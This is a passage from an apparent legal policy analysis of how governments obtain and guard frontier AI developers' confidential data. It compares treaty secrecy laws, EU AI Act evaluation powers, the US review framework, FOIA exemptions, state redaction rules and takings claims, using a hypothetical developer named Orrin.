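The exceptions are wide, however. Even without the firm's consent, the Act allows disclosure for the purposes of the Convention or the Act, for criminal investigations, for import and export controls, in a public emergency, for national security and for the International Court of Justice. These exceptions override any other duty of secrecy, including a contract. The exception for the Act's own purposes does not cover the government's annual report to Parliament. Under an AI law with the same exceptions, officials could give the plan of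 Orrin's main cluster to an intelligence service without telling Orrin. The duty of secrecy also lasts only as long as the business does. If Orrin went bankrupt and nobody took over its business, officials could disclose its training methods while its creditors were trying to sell them.

India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Gazette of India, 2000) makes the national authority responsible for keeping confidential information and technology secret. It also lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility that would harm India's security or economic interests. Refusing would protect secrets but defeat the purpose of the inspection. According to *Offences and Penalties*, on the website of the Indian authority (NACWC), someone who divulges confidential information faces between one year and life in prison, the same range as for making or using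 chemical weapons. But no court may hear a case without the central government's approval, so the government could block the prosecution of its own official.

| | United States | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can commit the offence | Serving and former officials; OPCW staff | Anyone | Anyone |
| Longest prison term | Five years | Two years | Life |
| Advance notice to the firm | 30 days, for disclosures in the national interest | None in the secrecy section | None in the penalties chapter |
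| Compensation for a leak | From the US government | None in the secrecy section | None in the penalties chapter |

India's possible life sentence looks like the strongest deterrent, but it may make officials reluctant to approve a prosecution over an industrial secret. A British or Indian firm that lost a secret would have to seek compensation under general law.

### What an AI law would need at the least

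None of these Acts alone would be enough to protect Orrin's file, but together with a few provisions from other countries they suggest a minimum standard.

1. Purpose limit. Officials may use the data only to check compliance with the AI law. Tanzman and Kellman found such a rule in Germany's chemical weapons legislation, and Finland's forbids officials to "reveal or use" a business secret without authorisation.
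2. Named recipients. The statute lists the bodies that may receive the data. Britain lists permitted purposes instead, which leaves a firm guessing who holds its file.
3. Notice before disclosure. The firm has 30 days to object, as in the United States, and the rule also covers transfers abroad. Tanzman and Kellman warn that such safeguards must not hinder a state's declarations to the international body, so for routine declarations the authority could give notice when the firm files its data.
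4. Security standard. The authority stores the data on secure computers and records everyone who gains access to it, both of which Tanzman and Kellman recommend. An outside auditor should check that it does.
5. Offence. The crime covers contractors and former officials as well as serving ones, and it includes unauthorised copying and use. Prosecutors do not need a minister's permission.
6. Remedy. The state compensates the firm for leaks by its own officials and by international inspectors, and the American shift in the burden of proof applies to both.
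7. Deletion. The authority destroys or returns the data by a fixed date once it has finished the check. The secrecy provisions of the three Acts contain no such rule.

### A training report goes to a competitor

Suppose Weller, an analyst at Orrin's national authority, is checking Orrin's training report. He photographs its sixty pages with his phone and gives the pictures to Tessel, a domestic competitor that has offered him a job.

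The purpose limit and the offence apply as soon as Weller photographs the report, because copying it for himself has nothing to do with checking compliance. Under the American wording, he would commit the crime only when he passed the pictures on, by which time Orrin would have lost the secret. The case against him is simple because Tessel is not on the list of recipients.

Requiring notice before disclosure won't help here, because Weller will not announce what he is doing. The clause should therefore also require the authority to tell Orrin promptly when it suspects a breach. Otherwise, Orrin might find out only from an unexpected improvement in Tessel's next model.

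The access record shows that Weller opened the report on three evenings when none of his tasks required it. This is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the log does not record photographs taken with a phone. A ban on phones in the room where officials read such reports would at least have prevented the photographs.

Orrin's claim for compensation would probably depend on whether the state is responsible for an official who acts for private gain. The American Act covers acts "under color of" the law, which roughly means with the appearance of official authority, and a government lawyer could argue that selling photographs to a competitor is a purely private crime. An AI law should make the state liable whenever an official misuses access that comes with the job.

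Orrin also needs a quick order to stop Tessel from using the report. The American Act allows suits only against recipients that are foreign people or companies, so Orrin would have to rely on ordinary trade secret law against a domestic rival. If Orrin had to wait a year before claiming compensation, as in the American procedure for takings, the commercial advantage from the report might be gone by then.

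If the authority finished its check in March and had to delete the report within ninety days, Weller would find nothing to photograph in September. But the deletion rule would make no difference if he copied the report in the week it arrived.

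## What AI authorities in the EU and the US may obtain, and how they must guard it

The EU and the United States already collect secret data from frontier developers without relying on a treaty. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents and access to models, and fine companies that refuse. These rules are public, and a company that wants to sell in Europe can't opt out of them. The US federal government invites developers to submit models for review under a voluntary framework that it has not published. A company can in principle decline, but it may not see the rules until the White House invites it to take part.

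### What developers must record and report in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Each provider must keep technical documentation, including:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the training methods and the main design choices;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it;
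- the amount of computation used in training, the training time and the energy consumed.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also document the results of their safety tests. A provider hands over its documentation only when the Commission or a national authority asks for it. It has to publish only a summary of the training content.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Orrin's run of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations is about ten times the threshold, so if Orrin sells its model in Europe, the Commission may hear of the model before Orrin's competitors do. The Commission then publishes a list of such models, subject to the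 protection of trade secrets. Rivals learn from the list that a run crossed the threshold but not by how much.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. "Any other information" could include things Orrin does not have to document, such as the plan of its main cluster. Providers of systemic-risk models must secure the physical infrastructure that holds the model, so the Commission could ask for the plan to check that Orrin has done so. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

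### Access to the model itself

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules and took effect in August 2026. The Commission can require access to the model through an API (which lets other software send it requests), and to the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model. Evaluators may inspect and modify the model's internal state while they use it. They can be given every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the provider must remove technical constraints that would materially hinder them.

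The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the components, the technical means and the conditions. Suppose the Commission wants to know whether Orrin's model would explain how to make a pathogen if someone removed its safeguards. The Commission's evaluators would need to alter the model, perhaps by changing the weights, but they would not need Orrin's memo on failed experiments. The Regulation does not specify where this work takes place, so the Commission could choose a room at Orrin or a copy of the model on its own servers. Orrin has no right to insist that the work be done on its premises.

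The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. If Orrin could read the evaluators' prompts, it would learn the test questions and could train its next model to pass. But the logs are also Orrin's evidence of what the evaluators opened or copied, and the Regulation does not expressly require the Commission to keep its own log, whereas the OPCW must keep one. An encrypted log that only an independent third party could open would protect the test questions and preserve the evidence.

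The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months and assess whether they have information security protocols. The experts must maintain "appropriate" protocols throughout their appointment. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds them to professional secrecy, even after they leave. A provider may object to an expert only on the criteria in Article 92, which concern expertise, independence and objectivity. It cannot object on the grounds of poor security, although the Commission can dismiss an expert for it.

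Documents and source code must normally be sent to the Commission electronically, with a qualified electronic signature. The signature proves who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't hide the contents. The Regulation itself doesn't require encryption, though the Commission may issue technical specifications for transmission that could require it.

### How a firm defends its secrets

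Once the Commission has opened proceedings that may lead to a fine, Article 9 of the Regulation generally forbids it to disclose business secrets and provides a procedure for disputes about what is secret. If Orrin's memo on training methods were in the file, the procedure would run like this:

1. The Commission may tell Orrin to mark the passages it considers secret, justify each claim and supply a redacted version with a short description of every deletion.
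2. If Orrin fails to do this, the Commission may treat the memo as not confidential.
3. If the Commission rejects Orrin's claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must inform Orrin, which then has one week to object.
4. If Orrin objects, the Commission may still decide to disclose the memo, but it must give reasons and wait at least a week after notifying Orrin.

Orrin might have only that last week to persuade the EU's General Court to suspend the decision, whereas the American chemical weapons Act normally gives firms 30 days' notice. Unlike the OPCW's rules, Article 9 lets the Commission demand a justification for each claim, which discourages companies from marking everything as secret. But a week is very little time to work out what a rival could infer from a technical memo.

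The documents are more exposed when the proceedings concern a different company. Suppose the Commission proceeds against Tessel, Orrin's competitor, and has documents from Orrin in its file. Tessel has a right to defend itself, so the Commission must generally let a limited number of Tessel's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the whole file without redactions. These advisers may not pass the contents on to Tessel, but they may later go to work there. If they do so within three years of the end of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents, though a technical expert could still remember what was in them.

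The Commission can, in exceptional circumstances, withhold a document from these advisers if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's importance for the defence. It can also require them to read the document at its premises. Orrin's memo would be a good candidate for either measure. A company that volunteers documents agrees that the Commission may give this kind of access, so Orrin has some reason to wait for a formal demand.

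### The general duty in Article 78

Article 9 covers only information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has formally opened. But the Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 without opening proceedings. So Orrin could hand over its training records and give evaluators access to its weights without Article 9 ever applying.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act fills most of this gap. It requires the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work. It expressly protects trade secrets and source code, except in the cases that the EU's trade secrets directive exempts, such as journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. However, it does not require the authority to warn a firm before disclosure or set a period for objections, so before proceedings open, Orrin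 can rely on a duty of secrecy but has no procedure for contesting a planned disclosure. If the Commission later opens proceedings and puts the earlier material in its file, Article 9 presumably covers that material too, though its wording is open to dispute. Extending the notice procedure to everything the Commission obtains would remove the doubt.

Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. But it sets no fixed date for deletion, and the Commission's investigations can be long. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to ten years plus any time in court. It could plausibly argue that it needed Orrin's training records for a decade.

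### Trade secrets as a reason to refuse

Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of secrecy on the authorities that receive data and gives companies no right to withhold it. The text therefore gives little support to the objection that companies will use the article to block oversight, for example by calling test results a trade secret and declining to hand them over. The interests the article protects include "inspections, investigations or audits" as well as trade secrets. Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' power to exchange information and issue warnings, so the Commission could warn the public about a dangerous model even if the evidence came from a confidential file.

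A company's best argument would be that paragraph 2 lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. Orrin could say that the Commission can judge the model through an API and so does not strictly need the source code. This might gain Orrin some delay, but it would not let the company veto the request, because the EU courts would settle that dispute. The case would concern only that one request, and going to court does not by itself suspend the deadline.

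Paragraph 3 requires consultation before anyone discloses certain information that authorities have exchanged in confidence. It does not help Orrin much either, because it gives the right to be consulted only to the authority that supplied the information and, in some law enforcement cases, to the body using the system.

The objection is more persuasive about oversight by the public. Article 78 does not require evaluation findings to be published, and outside researchers cannot check a conclusion if they are not allowed to see the evidence. Companies have a strong incentive to mark too much as secret, and the Regulation has no procedure for making them justify those markings until proceedings open.

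### Whether the Commission can guard what it may take

The opposite worry is that the Commission may obtain more than it can keep safe. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" but sets no technical standard, requires no outside audit and provides no criminal penalty for officials who leak. The Act protects the state's own secrets more strictly. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation must stay on their premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may read it. Neither protection applies to a frontier developer's weights, which are worth far more to a thief.

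Unlike the OPCW, which disclaims such liability, the EU must compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties, under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A company would have to prove that a sufficiently serious breach caused it a loss. The American chemical weapons Act, by contrast, shifts the burden of proof to the government.

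The worry seems moderate for ordinary documents, since the Commission has handled confidential business files in competition cases for decades. It is serious for model weights, because foreign intelligence services have much more reason to steal a frontier model than a cartel's price lists. The Commission could avoid most of this risk by specifying in each access decision that its evaluators will work on the provider's own machines, but the Regulation does not oblige it to do so.

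### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict a government's power to demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which entered into force in 2020, bars each country from requiring access to the source code of another member's companies, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using their software. Regulators may still demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The EU's 2020 trade agreement with Britain contains a similar ban, with exceptions that include regulators' demands made to protect the public safety of users online.

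An evaluation of a single model, such as one under Article 92, would fit the American wording fairly easily. A law that made every developer deposit its training code before release would be harder to defend, because the deposit would be a condition of sale. Neither agreement mentions model weights, and a company would struggle to argue that they are "source code", since no programmer writes them. A treaty that provided for routine inspection of AI code would need an express exception from such clauses.

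### The American order

The US reviews frontier models under a presidential order rather than a statute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access to it. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The agencies test the models' cyber capabilities in a classified process.

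Under the order, the government has access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives early access to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and that the arrangement gives the federal government a pre-release copy of the model. The order requires only "access", however, which a developer might be able to provide without handing over a copy.

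The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use is valuable, as Monsanto's complaint about its pesticide data showed. But the order leaves all the details to the framework. Under its final section, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court against the government or its staff. If Orrin's model leaked during a review, Orrin would have to rely on whatever agreement it had signed or on older law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

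### What is known about the framework

A White House official said in August that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most public information about its safeguards comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with White House meetings.

| Subject | The order | What Axios reported about the framework |
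|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Period of access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a nearly finished model |
| Storage | "Appropriate" cybersecurity | High-security environments |
| Access logs | No mention | Detailed logs of who opens the models |
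| Staff | "Appropriate" protection against insider risk | Limits on employees' access |
| Deletion after the review | No mention | No mention |

Axios did not specify whose employees face limits. Limits on government staff would resemble the OPCW's need-to-know rule. Limits on the developer's staff might stop anyone from altering or stealing the model during the review. Storage in a high-security environment suggests that the government receives a copy, but the environment could also be a locked-down server at the developer. If the report about logs is right, the American framework is better than the European Regulation on logging, although how much better depends largely on who keeps the logs and whether the developer may read them.

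Axios also reported that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, which makes it harder for a developer to know who holds its data. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that malicious actors might target the model details collected in federal systems. It also predicted that participating companies would face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of adversarial tests. A voluntary review could therefore collect much of what the EU requires developers to document.

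### The agreements with the Commerce Department

Developers were giving the US government early access to models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI first made testing agreements with the Commerce Department in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the department has since renegotiated those agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before and after their release. CAISI has become the main federal unit for testing AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and it shares information about models' capabilities with the public.

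The order does not mention the agreements, but the law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concludes that the order builds on them and adds classified evaluation by national security agencies. The Commerce Department negotiated the agreements but is only consulted on the framework's design. A developer could therefore submit the same model under both arrangements, to different officials and possibly on different secrecy terms. WilmerHale advises companies to examine how the two interact. It expects them to negotiate over how trade secrets and weights are handled, and over whether critical infrastructure operators, as well as federal agencies, would receive information.

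### How freely a developer can negotiate

A developer can insist on good secrecy terms only if it can realistically decline to take part. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

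The Center, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence, and WilmerHale understood it to leave the timing of public release to developers. But WilmerHale wrote that on the day of the order, before any of these events. A developer that has seen two competitors' releases held up will probably hesitate to reject the government's terms, even if those terms protect its weights poorly.

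### Criticism of the framework's secrecy

The rules that protect companies' data can be public even when the data is secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the White House AI framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry did not know which models or partners it covered, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). It was also unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

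A White House official told Axios that the government need not broadcast a document to everyone merely because it is unclassified. A better reason for secrecy is that a document describing where the government keeps models and who guards them would help an intruder. But the government could publish the duties to log access, delete files and avoid other uses without helping a thief. The EU and the OPCW publish their confidentiality rules. Unless the US does too, a developer outside the American framework cannot compare its protections with those of the EU and the OPCW, and Congress cannot check whether officials are following the framework.

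The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority on 7 August, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). It sued four federal bodies for the records on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records (60 pages) and would release none.

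One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, or with an order that classifies the testing process but not the framework. The framework may quote classified thresholds, but the government could normally black those out and release the rest. The government says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the records for release.

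Another 28 records are messages to AI developers about which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The earliest dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was complete. The government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security purposes. Customer lists are ordinary confidential business information, and the companies have good reason to want them withheld. The seven pages of rules, however, are the government's own document. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by early November on whether the government may keep them secret.

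## Public access laws, redactions and the property claim in trade secrets

Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request rules that the government had written. Anyone, including a journalist, litigant or competitor, can also use it to request documents that a company filed with a federal agency. They don't have to give a reason. Whether the company's secrets stay secret then depends mainly on two of the Act's nine exemptions.

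### A request for Orrin's file in Washington

Suppose a federal agency holds three of Orrin's documents: the memo on training methods, the safety test report, and a report on an incident in which the model bypassed one of its safeguards. A reporter requests all three. The agency has 20 working days to answer, but agencies often take longer.

Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from anyone outside the federal government. For decades, most courts treated information that a firm had to file as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or to make such information harder for the government to obtain. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department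 of Agriculture how much individual shops took in food stamps, and a grocers' association fought to keep the figures secret. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Three of the nine justices objected that a firm's habit of keeping something secret cannot be enough, since the purpose of the Act is to give people information they could not otherwise get.

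The Court left open whether a firm needs the government's assurance of confidentiality at all. Justice Department guidance issued later that year advised agencies that information is not confidential if the government indicated when collecting it that it would be published. A statement on a filing form can therefore determine whether the information is released in response to a request made years later.

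Orrin's memo passes the test easily, because Orrin has never shown it to outsiders. The unpublished prompts and methods in the safety test report would also qualify, but Orrin would struggle to argue that it customarily keeps all its test results private, because developers publish many of theirs. The incident report is the hardest to protect. In a 2023 case about companies that supplied a drug for executions, the federal appeals court in Washington held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release could hurt a business. An incident report that only embarrasses Orrin might therefore fall outside Exemption 4.

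Since 2016, an agency that withholds information under the exemption must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. Some judges read this as requiring harm to the firm's commercial interests, which restores part of the test the Supreme Court rejected in 2019. The agency must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the secrets.

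Exemption 3 avoids most of these arguments. It covers documents that another federal statute exempts, provided that the statute either leaves officials no discretion or specifies the kinds of material to withhold. The American chemical weapons Act uses this route. If an AI statute did the same for training records, the agency would only have to establish that Orrin's memo was a training record. But a statute passed since late 2009 must expressly cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3. If the drafters forget the citation, the firm will have to rely on Exemption 4. They could also exempt too much, because Exemption 3 has no public interest test and can cover documents whose release would be harmless.

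### Orrin's chance to object

An executive order that President Reagan signed in 1987 lets firms such as Orrin mark documents as confidential when they file them. If the agency thinks it may have to release the documents, it must normally notify Orrin and allow a reasonable time for objections. If it rejects the objections, it must explain why in writing and wait a reasonable number of days before releasing anything.

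Orrin can then sue to stop the release. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gives a company the right to bring such a case, but that the company can ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court normally looks only at the evidence the agency had, so Orrin must put its whole case in the letter of objection. The letter would have to explain what a competitor could build or work out from each passage, not just call the material proprietary.

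### The European right of access

Regulation 1049/2001 gives every citizen and resident of the EU a right of access to documents that the EU institutions hold, including documents they received from companies. The institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection or investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such override. Article 78 of the AI Act, which binds the Commission to secrecy, applies alongside the EU right of access and does not expressly repeal it.

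If a reporter in Lyon asked the Commission for Orrin's safety test report, the Commission would have 15 working days to reply. It would have to consult Orrin unless the answer was already clear, and consider releasing part of the report. If it refused, the reporter could ask it to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court.

The override proved weak in the best-known case about AI. The EU funded iBorderCtrl, a research project in which an animated border guard questioned travellers while software examined their faces for signs of lying. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later sat in the European Parliament, asked the EU's research funding agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld most of them to protect the companies and universities involved.

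In 2021 the General Court annulled part of the refusal. It held that the agency should have released passages that discussed lie detection and automated risk assessment in general, because they revealed nothing about the consortium's own product, but could withhold the assessments of iBorderCtrl itself. The court accepted that the public had an interest in debating such technology, but did not think this interest outweighed the commercial ones, partly because the project was still at the research stage and the consortium already had to publish its results. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

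Someone requesting documents about Orrin's model would have a stronger case if the model were already on sale or in use by the police. Citing the dangers of AI in general would probably fail. The requester would have to connect a particular document to a particular public need, which is difficult without having read the document.

Firms sometimes lose too. In January 2020 the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report that the drug company PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep secret, because PTC had not explained concretely how disclosing particular passages would harm it. A safety test report on an AI model is more like a clinical study than a research consortium's files, so Orrin could not rely on the iBorderCtrl case to keep every page secret. But the EU courts presume that whole categories of investigation files, such as those in cartel cases, are confidential,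 and the Commission could ask them to treat files from AI investigations the same way.

### What California and New York let firms black out

The leading American state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish some documents and file others in confidence, whether or not anyone requests them. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement text appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

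Both laws let a developer redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but neither law requires it to show that text to anyone.

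| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incident reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Exempt | Exempt, though the clause cites the wrong section |
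| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The summaries that California's SB 53 keeps confidential were originally going to be public. According to a committee analysis by the California Legislature, an amendment removed assessments of internal use from the bill's disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any limit on access to official records. The justification in SB 53 is that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and it does not mention trade secrets. The exemption has no end date, even though its stated reason would no longer apply if the danger passed.

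New York's exemption is drafted more loosely. It covers assessments of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. The error probably comes from copying the structure of the California Act, where the equivalent reference is correct. A requester could argue that the summaries are not exempt. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature plainly meant it, but a firm shouldn't have to depend on that.

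The New York office may create further reporting duties by regulation. The exemption names only two kinds of report, so anything else the office required, such as a follow-up file after an incident, would depend on the general exemption for commercial information in the state's public records law. In both states, a report that the authority passes to a federal agency is also subject to FOIA. A state exemption doesn't count as a statute for Exemption 3, and whether Exemption 4 covers the report is again open to dispute.

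### Who checks the redactions

Two weeks before SB 53 became law, Hattingh argued that bills like it resolved every conflict between secrecy and safety in favour of secrecy. A firm may redact a genuine trade secret that outsiders need to understand a risk, such as a testing procedure that a rival could reconstruct from its basic premise. It may also redact a passage because it is embarrassing, even if it is only arguably a trade secret. Courts usually decide whether information is a trade secret only when someone sues, and until then the firm's view prevails.

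The final laws did not address this criticism. The draft of the RAISE Act that Hattingh examined let New York's attorney general and its homeland security division request the unredacted document. The replacement text lacks that power. Lawmakers based it largely on California's law after the governor had reportedly threatened to substitute the California law outright or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

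Hattingh proposes two remedies. Under the first, a developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the passage for another reason, such as national security, and the law could exempt model weights in any case. Under the second, the developer would send its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the developer and considering other ways for it to disclose the substance. Federal law on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already let officials challenge secrecy claims, and the chemicals law lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

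There is a reasonable case for leaving redaction to firms. Orrin knows better than an attorney general what Tessel could infer from a paragraph on testing. To review the redactions, officials would also need the passages that Orrin considers most sensitive, which would create another copy that could be stolen. The attorney general could already sue for a penalty over a redaction that is not "necessary", because it makes the document non-compliant, and both Acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

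The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because an attorney general who has seen only the redacted text has little basis for a lawsuit and would have to use general investigative powers to see what was removed. The worry about extra copies is sound, but officials could read the unredacted text at Orrin's office without taking a copy. The argument from expertise supports giving the firm the first decision on redactions, as Hattingh also would, but not the only one. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that California has since set standards for third-party audits of AI systems. Audits could be another way to check redactions, although Hattingh doubts that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or the expertise to settle disputed claims.

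Hattingh's first remedy would accomplish less under SB 53 than he hoped, because a firm can simply leave out what it would otherwise redact. California requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" matters such as testing and mitigation, and to summarize its assessments. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A rule against redaction would have more effect under the New York wording, because leaving out the detail is itself a breach.

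### When disclosure becomes a taking

A legislature that wants to override a firm's secrecy must account for the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the pesticide case, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under this rule. The result depended on when Monsanto had filed its data.

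Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and forbade the Environmental Protection Agency to disclose them. Monsanto had relied on that guarantee, so disclosing those data, or using them in ways the old law did not allow, would be a taking. The Court found no taking for data filed before the guarantee existed. It also found none for data filed after Congress changed the law in 1978, because by then Monsanto knew what the agency might do with its research and chose to seek a licence anyway. The Court refused to block the statute and left Monsanto to claim compensation, so Hattingh is wrong to describe it as striking down part of the statute.

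When a rule does not destroy all of a property's economic value, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic damage, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The Supreme Court decided *Monsanto* on the second factor, the owner's expectations. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls the third "often mysterious".

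Massachusetts lost such a case even though it had never promised to keep the information secret. Its law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish if doing so might reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), but Musser explains that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely and is therefore a taking, with no need to weigh other factors. The other thought that this rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the Penn Central test, which does weigh several factors. The companies expected secrecy because they had long been allowed to keep their recipes to themselves.

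The disagreement makes the decision a weak precedent. But the decision should still worry anyone drafting an AI law, because trade secrecy is often AI companies' only legal protection. Musser points out that training produces model weights without the human authorship that copyright requires, and that patent law excludes abstract ideas. AI companies therefore have more reason than most companies to bring such cases.

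### xAI's challenge in California

The first major test, now under way, is a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics that include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, and how the developer cleaned them. It applies to systems released since 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague.

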